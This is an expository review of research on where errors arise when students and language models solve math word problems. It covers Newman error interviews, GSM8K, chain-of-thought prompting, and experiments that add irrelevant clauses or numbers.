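# Comprehension, arithmetic and irrelevant clauses: why students and language models get math word problems wrong

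## How a word problem is solved, and where it can go wrong

A mathematical word problem is a short text that describes a situation and ends with a question, which the reader answers by calculating with quantities from the text. Psychologists and education researchers have studied how students solve such problems since at least the 1960s. Computer scientists now also use them to test language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A student or model that gives a wrong answer may have misunderstood the story, or may have understood it and made an arithmetic mistake.

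Researchers mostly attribute students' errors on word problems to difficulty understanding the problem rather than to weak arithmetic. Mayer and Hegarty cite a 1986 national assessment in the United States, in which nearly all the 17-year-olds tested could do basic arithmetic but nearly all failed multi-step word problems. The comparison is loose, since these problems also require more arithmetic, but many later studies point to the same conclusion.

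At which stage of the solution do language models' errors arise? And if a model gets a problem right but fails once an irrelevant clause is added, what can we infer about how it was solving the original problem?

### From the text to the answer

Weng earns $12 an hour babysitting, and yesterday she babysat for 50 minutes. How much did she earn? Most theories assume that a student first reads the text and pictures the situation. Pay grows with time, and Weng worked a little less than an hour, so she should get a little less than $12. Researchers call this picture a situation model, and understanding the situation and the question is comprehension. From the situation model, the student sets up the expression 12 × 50/60 (formulation), works out its value, 10 (computation), and reports that Weng earned $10. The 60 isn't in the text, so the student has to supply it from knowing what an hour is.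 This is one reason to think that the situation model contributes to the solution.

The psychologists Walter Kintsch and James Greeno published the best-known version of this account in 1985. Kintsch (1983), in *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems*, had already sketched it with a simpler story, in which Joe has 3 marbles and Tom gives him 5 more. The reader breaks the sentences into propositions, small units of meaning, and organises them into a "text base". At the same time, the reader builds a problem model, which holds only sets of objects and their owners, sizes and roles. In this story, there is a starting set of 3, a transferred set of 5 and a resulting set of unknown size. The reader chooses addition because of how these sets are related. Fletcher (1985), in *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems*, turned the theory into a program, WORDPRO, which solved all 14 types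 of one-step problem in its range. This shows that the steps are enough to produce answers, but not that children follow them. WORDPRO also started from ready-made propositions, so it didn't simulate how a reader gets them from the text.

Kintsch treated the problem model as the reader's model of the situation. Gros, Thibaut and Sander (2020), in *Semantic congruence in arithmetic*, credit the educational psychologist Kurt Reusser with separating the two. In Reusser's account, the solver first represents the episode as it unfolds, then reduces it to what the question needs, and only then moves to the mathematics. Gros and colleagues object that this account assumes the reader's representation mirrors the text, which leaves little room for two readers to represent the same text differently. In the Weng problem, for example, a reader whose own babysitter bills part of an hour as a full hour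 might reasonably answer $12.

The psychologist Richard Mayer and others divided the process more coarsely, into a comprehension phase and a solution phase. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, adopt this division but add that the phases usually interleave: people read a clause, write down part of the calculation, and return to the text. The prospect of difficult arithmetic can also change how people formulate a problem. Gros and colleagues describe an experiment by Thevenot and Oakhill in which adults had to find how many more marbles John and Tom have together than Paul. When John, Tom and Paul had 29, 13 and 26 marbles, people usually added John's and Tom's and then subtracted Paul's. With 749, 323 and 746, they tended to subtract Paul's from John's first and then add Tom's, which is much less work. The stages are therefore better understood as tasks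 to complete than as steps in a fixed order.

Hegarty and colleagues (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, proposed that unsuccessful solvers base their plan on numbers and keywords picked out of the problem, a strategy the researchers call direct translation, while successful solvers base it on a model of the situation. *Robust Understanding of Word Problems with Extraneous Information* gives an example from childhood, the rule that if the word "altogether" occurs, you add the two numbers. In the Weng problem, the numbers are 12 and 50 and "an hour" suggests multiplication, so direct translation gives 12 × 50 = 600. The arithmetic is correct, but the formulation is wrong. A solver who pictured the situation would see that $600 is too much for less than an hour's work at $12 an hour.

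But suppose Weng had worked 3 hours. Direct translation then gives 12 × 3 = 36, which is correct, and nobody marking the answer could tell that the solver hadn't pictured the situation. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) note in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* that such shortcuts often succeed on standard problems, which can be solved by arithmetic on the given numbers, with no check against reality.

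### What a final answer hides

A solver who makes a computation error might write 12 × 50/60, round 50/60 to 0.8, and answer $9.60. A marker who sees the working can easily tell this solver from the one who wrote 12 × 50, and could still make a decent guess from the final answers alone, 9.60 and 600.

An answer of $12 is harder to diagnose from the number alone, because errors at different stages can produce it. One solver treats 50 minutes as an hour's work, which misrepresents the situation in the problem. Another sets up 12 × 50/60 correctly but rounds the fraction to 1. Even a right answer doesn't prove that the solver understood the problem, because someone with no idea what to do might subtract the minutes worked from the minutes in an hour: 60 − 50 = 10.

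If lucky hits of that kind are set aside, a correct answer requires both a right formulation (which here includes having understood the story) and a right computation:

P(correct) = P(formulation right) × P(computation right, given a right formulation)

A test that records only final answers can give the same score to a solver who needs help with reading and one who needs help with arithmetic. Suppose one solver sets up 90 percent of problems correctly and correctly computes 60 percent of those, while another sets up 60 percent correctly and computes 90 percent of those. Both get 54 percent of the answers right (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54). With a perfect calculator, the first would get 90 percent and the second 60 percent. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, criticize the standard way of scoring language models for this reason, and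 they use a version of the Weng problem to illustrate a test that scores the two skills separately.

The condition "given a right formulation" matters because a solver's accuracy on all the computations can differ from its accuracy on the problems it can set up. Suppose a tester hands the solver every expression ready-made, and the solver computes 60 percent of them correctly. If stories that are hard to set up also tend to have hard sums, the solver will do better than 60 percent on the problems it can set up. If it can formulate 90 out of 100 problems correctly and compute 60 of the ready-made expressions correctly, it could get both steps right on anywhere from 50 to 60 problems. Separate scores for the two skills therefore only narrow the final score to a range.

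### Language models and their written steps

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to estimate which token is likely to come next. A token is a word, a number, or part of either. Given a problem, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, uses those probabilities to pick one, and appends it to the text. It repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end. Strohmaier and colleagues conclude from this that a model completing "three plus two is" has merely learned that "five" usually follows and does not calculate anything.

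That conclusion goes too far, because choosing tokens one at a time describes how the text comes out but not how the network computes the probabilities. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from 2024, and report a sequence that resembles the one in the theories about students. Under their scheme, the model would solve the Weng problem by reducing the story to a rate of x dollars an hour and a time of y minutes, planning the operations x × y/60, substituting 12 and 50 for x and y, and computing the answer. The scheme splits formulation into planning the operations and then binding the numbers to them, and each part can fail separately. The Weng problem wouldn't reveal one of those failures, because a solver who swaps the numbers, taking the rate to be 50 and the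 time 12, still gets 50 × 12/60 = 10.

Most models now write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to do this by putting a few worked solutions in front of the question, and they called the steps a chain of thought. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the model answered at once, it gave 27, which can't be reached by adding or subtracting 23, 20 and 6, so it is unclear where the number came from. With a chain of thought, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Written steps can help a person check the answer, and they can also help the model, because it predicts each new token from the text so far, including those steps. Developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

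When a model writes out its steps, a reader can look for the first error, as a teacher does with a pupil's written work or an interviewer using Newman's method does with a student's spoken answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, had reached the right answer. The reasoning was sound in 48 of them, and in the other 2 the answer was right by coincidence. This suggests that lucky correct answers, which the product formula leaves out, are rare, at least for one 2022 model on one set of problems. It is less clear that the steps record how the model got its answer. Wei and colleagues write only that a chain of thought suggests how a model might have reached it.

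The problems in that check and Weng's problem come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Roughly 7,500 are for training models and 1,000 for testing them. People wrote the problems and a solution to each in ordinary language. The solution to Weng's problem first finds the pay per minute, 12/60 = 0.2 dollars, and then the total, 0.2 × 50 = 10. The expression 12 × 50/60 is equally good, so a test of formulation can't simply check for a match with the printed solution. Solutions take between two and eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and the designers held that a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem.

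The more steps a solution has, the more likely it is to go wrong. If a solver gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and errors are independent, a two-step solution comes out right about 90 percent of the time and an eight-step one about 66 percent. The models that Cobbe and colleagues trained, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, miscalculated so often that the researchers gave them a calculator, which moves the second factor in the formula towards 1 and doesn't change the first. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6 percent when trained to write out its steps, but only 5.2 percent when trained to give the answer directly.

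GSM8K became the common benchmark and appears in 146 of the 213 studies of language models and word problems that Strohmaier and colleagues reviewed. GPT-3 originally solved 16 percent of it without special prompting. When Strohmaier's team ran its own tests in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solved standard problems almost without error. Because such models make so few mistakes on the original problems, evidence about which stage goes wrong has to come largely from older or smaller models, models that must answer without a chain of thought, or altered problems.

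### One clause too many

The most common alteration is to add a distractor clause, which is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. If the problem also mentions that Weng's cousin, who babysits next door, earns $15 an hour, the answer is still $10. A solver who answers $12.50 has used the cousin's rate (15 × 50/60). In Kintsch's theory, a competent reader handles such clauses without trouble. If the marble story mentions that Tom's marbles are blue, the colour goes into the text base but never affects the problem model.

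Such an answer does not necessarily mean that the solver never had a situation model. The paper that introduced GSM-NoOp, a set of GSM8K-style problems with irrelevant clauses, comes to much that conclusion about language models. It attributes their errors to surface matching, in which they choose steps because the wording resembles problems they have seen before, whatever the situation requires. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that lower scores on altered problems may come mainly from arithmetic errors. Qu and Gomes accept that the clause causes errors, but attribute them to the planning of operations within an otherwise orderly process.

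Here too, the final answer doesn't show where the solver went wrong. If the solver responds to the longer text with 12 × 50/60 = 9.60, the clause about the cousin has not affected the formulation, but a test that compares scores with and without the clause will count the error as a failure of understanding. An answer of $12.50 also has a more charitable explanation than surface matching. Kintsch observed that readers of word problems rely on specialised strategies learned in school and draw inferences that only the genre's conventions justify. Someone who has learned from hundreds of such texts that every number is there to be used may picture Weng's situation accurately and still feel obliged to use the 15.

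## What error interviews with students show

In the mid-1970s the Australian language educator Anne Newman developed a standard interview for finding out where a student went wrong on a problem. Researchers in Australia, Asia and the Pacific have since used it to classify thousands of errors. Soon after a written test, an interviewer picks a question that the student got wrong and asks the student to try it again without help. The interviewer then makes five requests, one for each stage that Newman thought a solver must pass. The examples of failures in the table come from Clements (1980), *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks*.

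| Request | Stage | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question aloud | Reading | Reads "fifty-six minus forty" as "fifty-six minutes forty", adds, and answers "96 hours" |
| Say what the question asks you to do | Comprehension | Asked when John goes to bed if he goes 15 minutes later than Sam, answers "15" |
| Say how you will find the answer | Formulation (Newman's "transformation") | Asked to share 24 sweets among 12 children, answers 144 |
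| Work it out, explaining as you go | Computation (Newman's "process skills") | Works out the change from $2.00 by a faulty method and gets $1.93 instead of 93 cents |
| Write down the answer | Encoding | Finds the right change but writes "93", with no unit |

The interviewer assigns each error to the first stage at which the student fails. If a student can't say how to find the answer, that is a formulation error, whether or not the student could have done the calculation. If the student gets the question right the second time and completes all five requests, the interviewer usually labels the error "careless". Clements admits that this label is "just another way of saying we don't know why" the student made the error. Some studies also put errors from lack of motivation in this category.

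Newman's reading stage covers only saying the words and symbols correctly, and it usually accounts for a few percent of errors. In *A Search for Reading Difficulties Among Erred Word Problems*, Knifong and Holtan (1976) interviewed 35 sixth-graders whose mistakes might have come from poor reading. The children could generally read the problems and explain the situation, but many didn't know how to solve them.

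Clements gives the example of two Grade 8 boys, John and Charles, who both got 22 out of 36 questions right. Interviews showed that ten of John's 14 errors came before the calculation, while Charles made six errors in the calculation and eight careless ones. Extra practice in arithmetic might therefore help Charles, but it would not address most of John's difficulties.

### The same test in Malaysia and Australia

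Ellerton and Clements (1996), in *Newman Error Analysis*, gave 24 questions to 206 Year 7 students, 145 in Malaysia and 61 in Australia. The Malaysian students worked in Bahasa Melayu and the Australians in English. The researchers had the translation checked by back-translation, and the students' teachers agreed that they had taught all the material. Experienced educators interviewed the students about their errors, and Ellerton and Clements checked the classification of every error, but they don't report how often two people classifying independently would agree.

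The table gives results for the whole test and for three questions that involve subtraction. The columns from "Reading" onwards break down the wrong answers.

| Question | Country | Answers wrong | Reading | Comprehension | Formulation | Computation | Encoding | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | Malaysia | 42% | 3% | 25% | 46% | 3% | 5% | 18% |
| All 24 | Australia | 34% | 1% | 12% | 44% | 14% | 4% | 24% |
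| 940 − 586 | Malaysia | 13% | 11% | 16% | 5% | 16% | 0% | 53% |
| 940 − 586 | Australia | 33% | 15% | 10% | 0% | 35% | 0% | 40% |
| School-absence story: 587 of 950 students came, so how many were away? | Malaysia | 12% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 71% |
| School-absence story: 587 of 950 students came, so how many were away? | Australia | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 0% | 55% |
| 20 boys and girls, 4 more girls than boys: how many boys? | Malaysia | 90% | 0% | 21% | 78% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
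| 20 boys and girls, 4 more girls than boys: how many boys? | Australia | 59% | 0% | 6% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

Across the whole test, formulation is the largest error category in both countries, much larger than computation. The school-absence word problem doesn't follow this pattern. Students got it wrong about as often as the bare calculation 940 − 586, and mostly for the same reasons. Putting a subtraction into a story doesn't seem to have made it harder when the need to subtract was obvious. Clements had earlier found a case where the story helped. More children could say how much of a cake was left after Bill took a quarter than could work out 1 − 1/4.

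Only the question about the boys and girls produced mainly formulation errors. Its arithmetic, (20 − 4)/2 = 8, is easier than that of the other two, but nothing in the wording suggests halving. The words "altogether" and "more" suggest addition, which would give 24 boys, more than the total of 20 children.

The figures for the whole test therefore depend heavily on which questions are in it. They also give more weight to hard questions, because a question that most students get wrong contributes more errors. In Malaysia the boys-and-girls question produced about 130 errors and the bare sum about 19, so it counts nearly seven times as much towards the Malaysian total. (The breakdowns for the bare sum and the absence story rest on only 17 to 20 errors per country, so small differences within them mean little.)

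The causes of error also vary between groups of students. In one question, Bella walks 15 km in 3 hours, and students had to work out how long 20 km would take her at the same speed. Nearly half of both the Malaysian and the Australian students got it wrong, but comprehension accounted for 37 percent of the Malaysian errors and 4 percent of the Australian ones. The questions' order of difficulty also differed between the two countries, with a rank correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 between groups within a country.

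One group of students can be better than another at computation but worse at formulation. The Australians subtracted less well than the Malaysians but got more of the test right, averaging 15.9 questions against 13.8. *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of What Is Basic* (Ellerton and Clements, 1992) reports a sharper contrast between fifth-graders in Delhi and Australia. On 940 − 586, 96 percent of the Delhi children were correct, against 75 percent of the Australians. But when told that Suniti had 5 shells, 3 fewer than Aarthi, only 42 percent of the Delhi children correctly worked out how many Aarthi had, against 73 percent of the Australians. The Delhi children attended an English-medium school, so some of that gap may come from the language of the test.

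### Other tests and other students

Earlier studies in Melbourne found that formulation accounted for a smaller share of errors. Newman's 1976 study covered 124 low achievers in Grade 6, who made 3,002 errors. Computation accounted for 26 percent of them, comprehension for 22 percent and formulation for 12 percent. But by Newman's count only 16 of the 40 questions required formulation, and on those 16 its share was 25 percent. Clements reports interviews from 1977 to 1979 with 542 children in Grades 5 to 7, mostly whole classes. Of their 5,158 errors, 29 percent were in computation, 26 percent in formulation and 9 percent in comprehension. That test also included bare sums, such as 940 − 586, on which formulation errors are unlikely because the calculation is already written out.

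Later studies in Southeast Asia found many more comprehension errors. Marinas and Clements interviewed 18 Malaysian Year 7 students in 1990 and classed 45 percent of errors as comprehension, 26 percent as formulation and 8 percent as computation. In 1991, Singhatat classed 60 percent of Thai ninth-graders' errors as comprehension and 8 percent as formulation. A 1992 study of Malaysian fifth-graders found 26 percent comprehension errors and 40 percent formulation errors. The split varies widely, but the two categories together make up 66 to 71 percent of the errors in all three studies. I trust the combined figure more than the split, because different interviewers may well draw the line between understanding a question and knowing what to do about it in different places.

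That line is hard to draw in individual cases. John, the Grade 8 boy with ten early errors, knew that he had to put three fractions in order but didn't know what 2/5 meant, and Clements classed this as a comprehension error. The line between formulation and computation can be just as unclear. Ellerton and Clements's 1992 review describes an 11-year-old who had eaten a quarter of a pizza while her brother ate two-thirds, and who answered that together they had eaten all of it. In the interview she correctly said that the problem called for adding, and she tried to do the sum by drawing the pizza. Ellerton and Clements called this a formulation error because she had no workable strategy, but it could as easily be a failure to compute 1/4 + 2/3.

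Older and stronger students make fewer errors in the early stages of solving a problem. In 1980, Clarkson found that only about 15 percent of errors by Melbourne students in Grades 10 and 11 first occurred at reading, comprehension or formulation. In the 1996 study, a top-stream class from a middle-class suburb of Perth made 28 percent of its errors in formulation, 15 percent in computation and 33 percent through carelessness.

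### Which errors count

Newman's rule of stopping at the first failure biases the error counts towards the early stages. Suppose a class formulates half of all problems wrongly and would also get half of all calculations wrong, independently of the formulation. Out of 100 problems, 50 are recorded as formulation errors. The students formulate the other 50 correctly but get the calculation wrong on 25 of them. Formulation then accounts for two-thirds of the recorded errors, although the class is equally bad at formulation and calculation.

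A fairer measure is how often students fail at a stage once they have reached it. The totals in the 1996 study allow a rough estimate, if answers with careless errors count as having passed every stage. The Malaysian students failed at formulation in about 22 percent of the answers that reached that stage, and at computation in about 2 percent of those that reached it. The Australian figures are about 15 and 6 percent. Both groups still failed more often at formulation, so the first-failure rule alone doesn't explain the result.

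The careless errors are a bigger problem. A careless error on 940 − 586 is probably a slip in the subtraction, but it isn't counted as a computation error. If every careless error were a computation slip, the failure rate at computation would rise to about 13 percent in Malaysia and 16 percent in Australia. Formulation would still have the higher failure rate in Malaysia, but no longer in Australia. The true computation rates must lie between these figures and the ones that leave out careless errors, since students also misread questions through carelessness.

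These findings don't show how the students would have handled the calculations they never reached, and they may well have done worse than their classmates. Suchanec-Cooper, Dyson and Jordan (2025) found that sixth-graders with difficulties in mathematics made similar errors on bare fraction sums and on word problems, and struggled to identify the right operation. In *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (1984), reading ability and computational ability together explained 54 percent of the variation in 200 sixth-graders' accuracy, and 32 of those 54 percentage points were common to both abilities.

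The Australian researcher Casey tested this more directly in 1977 by having interviewers help students past each error and then let them continue. The 120 seventh-graders worked on problems with several steps. In 38 percent of the wrong answers they made three or more errors, most of which Newman's rule would have left out. Errors in choosing a strategy or skill still made up 41 percent of the total, and errors in carrying out the skills made up 27 percent. This is the best evidence that formulation is a weak point, though it comes from only one school.

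Counting every failed stage without giving such help has the opposite fault, because one early mistake can produce several later ones. Muhassanah and Nurcahyono (2025), in *Error Analysis in Solving Mathematical Word Problems Among Prospective Elementary Teachers*, gave four problems to 18 trainee teachers in Indonesia. They report that 33 percent of errors were in computation, 30 percent in encoding, 27 percent in formulation and 10 percent in comprehension. But their table lists the failed stages for each answer, so we can recount the errors by Newman's rule. Of the 31 wrong answers, 16 first fail at formulation, 9 at comprehension, 6 at computation and none at encoding.

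One trainee had to find the dimensions of an aquarium from the total length of its edges, but counted two edges of each length instead of four. The printed working solves that wrong equation correctly, yet the table also lists errors in computation and encoding for this trainee. The encoding figure is high partly because the definition of an encoding error includes any wrong final answer. In Clements's example, the encoding error was leaving out the word "cents".

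Sarwan, Fineldi and Panjaitan (2026), in *Analysis of Student Errors in Solving Algebra Problems*, also counted several errors per answer, finding 328 among 30 Indonesian eighth-graders who were each given four problems. Formulation errors made up 39 percent of the total, computation errors 27 percent and comprehension errors 19 percent. The mix again varied with the topic. On a story about the prices of notebooks and pencils, 44 percent of errors were in formulation and 21 percent in computation. On a question that supplied the function f(x) = 3x − 5, computation errors were slightly more common than formulation errors. However, some errors classed as computation look like mistakes in setting up the equation. For example, eleven students turned "twice the sum of that number and seven" into 2x + 7 instead of 2(x + 7).

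All these counts leave out students who got the right answer without understanding the problem, because the standard interview covers only wrong answers. White's *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis* describes a later version in which Ellerton and Clements also discussed correct answers, and could assign a correct answer to an error category if the student didn't adequately understand the question. Only this kind of interview would identify a student who relies on direct translation and happens to be right.

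There is therefore fairly good evidence that when children of about 10 to 13 face a word problem whose wording doesn't give away the operation, they most often get stuck before the calculation begins, either in understanding the question or in working out what to do. They might still have got the calculation wrong if they had reached it. The broader claim that students mostly fail at translation is too strong for mathematics tests in general, or for students of all ages.

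## Experiments that reword problems or add numbers for students

Newman's interviews don't show how students would have handled the calculations they never reached. An experimenter can find out by keeping the arithmetic the same and changing only the text. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988) gave young children 18 types of one-step story and the same calculations in bare numbers. In one story, Mary has 6 marbles and John has 2, and the child must say how many marbles John has less than Mary. First-graders got this right only 27 percent of the time, but they always got 6 − 2 right. This was an extreme case, but according to Koedinger and Nathan, the children did worse on the story in 14 of the 18 types and equally well on both versions in the other four.

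Since subtraction wasn't what made the marble problem hard, Cummins and colleagues looked for the cause by asking children to retell problems, before or after solving them, and to make up the final question for unfinished ones. Children who solved a problem tended to recall its structure accurately. Many wrong answers were correct for the problem the child thought the story described. The researchers traced much of the difficulty to a few expressions, such as "some", "altogether" and "more than". The retellings before solving are more convincing evidence, because a child who has already worked out a wrong answer may misremember the story to fit it.

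Rewording a problem can suggest an easier way to solve it, as well as remove a misunderstanding. Koedinger and Nathan describe a 1983 experiment by Hudson in which nursery school children heard about 5 birds and 3 worms. The children's answers were correct 17 percent of the time when they were asked how many more birds there were than worms, and 83 percent of the time when they were asked how many birds wouldn't get a worm. The second question suggests pairing birds with worms and counting the birds left over. Some of the children who got the first question wrong may have understood it but had no way to answer it.

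### When "fewer" means add

Other experiments use wording that suggests the wrong operation. In the problem about Suniti's and Aarthi's shells, Suniti has 5 shells, which is 3 fewer than Aarthi. The word "fewer" suggests 5 − 3, but Aarthi has 5 + 3. If the problem were worded as "Aarthi has 3 more shells than Suniti", the keyword would match the operation.

Solvers make more errors and usually take longer when a word such as "more" or "less" suggests the wrong operation. Lewis and Mayer named this the consistency effect in 1987 and found it even in college students. The typical mistake is a reversal, in which the solver adds instead of subtracting or subtracts instead of adding. Hegarty and colleagues compared people who made errors on such problems with people who didn't. They attributed the difference to direct translation, which means choosing an operation from the numbers and keywords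 without working out the situation described. They also found that successful solvers remembered problems more selectively.

A reversal is more informative than most wrong answers because the solver has usually chosen the wrong operation but calculated correctly. It fits direct translation well, but it would also fit a solver who tries to picture the situation, reverses the sentence while reading, and so pictures Aarthi with fewer shells than Suniti. Both solvers would answer 2, but they would need different remedies.

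### When a story helps

Most of the 67 high school mathematics teachers in one survey expected story problems to be harder for algebra students than matching equations. Koedinger and Nathan tested this with 76 students at an urban high school and then with 171 first-year algebra students at three others. They wrote each problem in three forms. In the story form, a waiter multiplies his hourly wage by the 6 hours he worked, adds $66 in tips and gets $81.90, and the student has to find the wage. The second form asks in words, without a story, for the number that gives 81.90 when multiplied by 6 and increased by 66. The third is the equation x × 6 + 66 = 81.90.

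The first group solved 66 percent of the stories, 62 percent of the problems in words without a story, and 43 percent of the equations. The second group scored 70, 61 and 42 percent. Since the words helped about as much without a story as with one, most of the advantage came from familiar language rather than the situation. Equations also have to be read and understood, and many of these students couldn't do that. The students left 26 percent of the equations blank, compared with 8 percent of the problems in words.

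The students also rarely solved the stories the way their teachers expected. When the unknown was at the start of the story, as in the waiter problem, they wrote an equation and manipulated it only 5 percent of the time. Half the time they worked backwards, which Koedinger and Nathan call unwinding: 81.90 − 66 = 15.90, and 15.90 ÷ 6 = 2.65. Unwinding does not require algebra, so a theory in which everyone first writes an equation would overestimate how hard the story is.

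The story did help with one thing, decimals. In problems without a story, students often lined up the digits wrongly and in effect added dollars to cents. They seldom did this when the numbers were a waiter's pay. Among otherwise sound solutions with decimals, 12 percent contained an arithmetic error if there was a story and 23 percent if there wasn't. Testing students on the bare sum may therefore underestimate how accurately they compute when there is a story.

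Equations have their own advantages when problems are more complicated. In *Trade-Offs Between Grounded and Abstract Representations*, Koedinger, Alibali and Nathan (2008) tested 153 students taking algebra courses at a state university and 65 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, whose self-reported scores on the mathematics SAT averaged 719 out of 800. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The Carnegie Mellon students had different simple problems, so the first three rows are blank for them.

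| Problem | Equation | Algebra courses, story | Algebra courses, equation | Carnegie Mellon, story | Carnegie Mellon, equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a donut, given the total bill | 7X + 0.12 = 2.57 | 80% | 79% | | |
| Waiter's hourly pay | 6X + 46 = 65.50 | 71% | 80% | | |
| Lottery prize, given each son's share | (X − 64) ÷ 3 = 20.50 | 83% | 23% | | |
| Boys in a class of 38 with 6 more girls than boys | X + (X + 6) = 38 | 54% | 71% | 86% | 92% |
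| Price of jeans before a 15% discount | X − 0.15X = 38.24 | 4% | 29% | 63% | 75% |
| Sum at which two currency exchanges charge the same | 5.7X − 22 = 5.4X | 5% | 41% | 82% | 94% |

In the last three problems, the unknown occurs twice. The discount on the jeans is 15 percent of the price the student is looking for, so the student has no known amount to add back, and unwinding fails. Students in the algebra courses who tried informal methods on such stories were right 7 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for those who used algebra.

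Koedinger and colleagues conclude that stories are easier for simple problems and equations are easier for complex ones. Both groups of students did better on the equations for all three complex problems. The evidence on simple problems is weaker. In the algebra courses, the stories' whole advantage came from the lottery problem, whose equation has brackets and a division sign in a form that textbooks rarely use. On the waiter problem, the equation was easier. The Carnegie Mellon students did slightly better on the stories for both of their simple problems (97 against 91 percent, and 94 against 88), and the high school experiments covered many more problems, so stories probably do have some advantage. The effect doesn't depend on stories that spell out the operations, as the high school ones did. When Koedinger and colleagues replaced phrases like "subtracted the $64" with "kept $64 for herself",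 scores on the simple stories hardly changed.

The fourth problem in the table has the same structure as the boys-and-girls question on which Malaysian and Australian children made mostly formulation errors. Printing the equation raised the algebra-course students' score from 54 to 71 percent, as we'd expect if formulation was part of the difficulty. The jeans problem was hard both to set up and to solve. Even with the equation printed, 71 percent of students got the answer wrong. If students who wrote the correct equation themselves solved it as often as those who were given it, only about one in seven set it up correctly (0.04/0.29 ≈ 0.14).

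Whether a story makes a problem harder therefore depends on what the experimenter compares it with and on who is reading. A six-year-old can read "6 − 2" but may not yet follow "how many less than". By fifteen, students follow the story easily but may be confused by an equation.

### Adding a number that nobody needs

In *The Demands of Simple and Complex Arithmetic Word Problems on Language and Cognitive Resources*, Hickendorff (2021) had 444 Dutch pupils in grades 3 to 6 each solve 16 bare sums, 16 ordinary word problems and 16 word problems with an irrelevant number. For example, if 684 contestants from 10 countries start a cycling race and 248 drop out, the 10 isn't needed to work out how many finish. Hickendorff expected the extra number to cause errors, especially among the younger pupils, but it made no detectable difference in any grade.

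The experiment was large enough to detect a large effect. There were about 110 pupils in each grade, and so nearly 1,800 answers of each kind. By a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, a drop of ten percentage points would have been obvious, though a drop of two or three might have been missed. Some of the extra numbers were also hard to dismiss. In another problem, Linda works 4 days for 37 euros a day and buys a box with 3 DVDs for 24 euros, and a pupil might be tempted to multiply 24 by 3. A pupil who used every number would have got these problems wrong. However, a third of the test problems had an unneeded number, so an alert pupil could have learned to look out for them.

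Other researchers have found that extra information hurts the performance of at least some children. Muth reported in 1984 that it lowered sixth-graders' accuracy, in the same study where reading and computational ability both contributed to scores. Most later research is about which children it affects.

*The disturbing effect of irrelevant information on Arithmetic Problem Solving* (Marzocchi, Cornoldi and colleagues, 2002) compared 20 fourth- and fifth-graders whose teachers rated them as inattentive with 20 others of the same IQ, gender and schooling. The two groups did equally well on problems with only the necessary information. When the problem also contained irrelevant information, the inattentive children more often chose the wrong procedure, whether that information came at the beginning or the end.

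A second experiment, with 19 inattentive children and 18 others, separated irrelevant numbers from irrelevant words. Both kinds led the inattentive children to make more procedural errors, while the groups differed less in calculation errors. In the terms used for Newman's interviews, the irrelevant information mainly affected formulation. But irrelevant words disturbed the inattentive children more than irrelevant numbers did, so the errors can't all come from putting the extra number into the sum. Details without numbers can also take up attention that a child needs to work out what to do.

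In *Selective Effect of Inhibition of Literal or Numerical Irrelevant Information*, Fiorillo, Marzocchi and Passolunghi (2005) found that irrelevant words did more harm to children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and irrelevant numbers did more harm to children with a learning difficulty in arithmetic. They suggest that the words overload memory, while the numbers may set off a wrong calculation. Only the wrong calculation resembles direct translation.

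Two studies of larger groups looked at a wider range of abilities. In *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems*, Wang, Fuchs and Fuchs (2016) tested 701 second-graders in the autumn on arithmetic, word problems, language, working memory and processing speed. In the spring, they gave the children word problems with and without irrelevant information. Hickendorff cites this work as finding that non-verbal reasoning, the ability to spot patterns and rules, is particularly important when a problem contains irrelevant information. Wang's thesis, *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, covered 140 third- and fifth-graders at risk of difficulties in mathematics. Language comprehension and the position of the irrelevant information both predicted their success, although position had made no difference to Marzocchi's inattentive children.

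Perhaps the most revealing experiments are those in *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information* (Passolunghi, Cornoldi and De Liberto, 1999), although they did not measure how much an extra number lowers accuracy. The researchers picked 15 poor problem solvers and 18 good ones with similar vocabularies from 300 Italian fourth-graders. The children listened to 12 problems and tried to repeat the relevant information after each one. Poor solvers recalled less of it than good solvers (an average of 30 items against 40) and more irrelevant information (9 against 5), such as the fact that the story took place in a pizzeria. Poor solvers later solved an average of 2.5 of the 12 problems, and good solvers 8.8.

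The poor solvers could apparently tell what mattered. When the same children underlined the relevant parts of written problems a few months later, the poor solvers marked 95 percent of the relevant information and the good solvers 99 percent. The poor solvers also underlined somewhat more of the irrelevant material, 31 percent compared with 21 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant in groups this small. Both groups could repeat lists of about four words, so the poor solvers' short-term memory was not worse in general. Passolunghi and colleagues conclude that the poor solvers had trouble keeping irrelevant information out of mind after they had processed it. Because the experiment compares existing groups, it can't show that this was why they failed at the problems.

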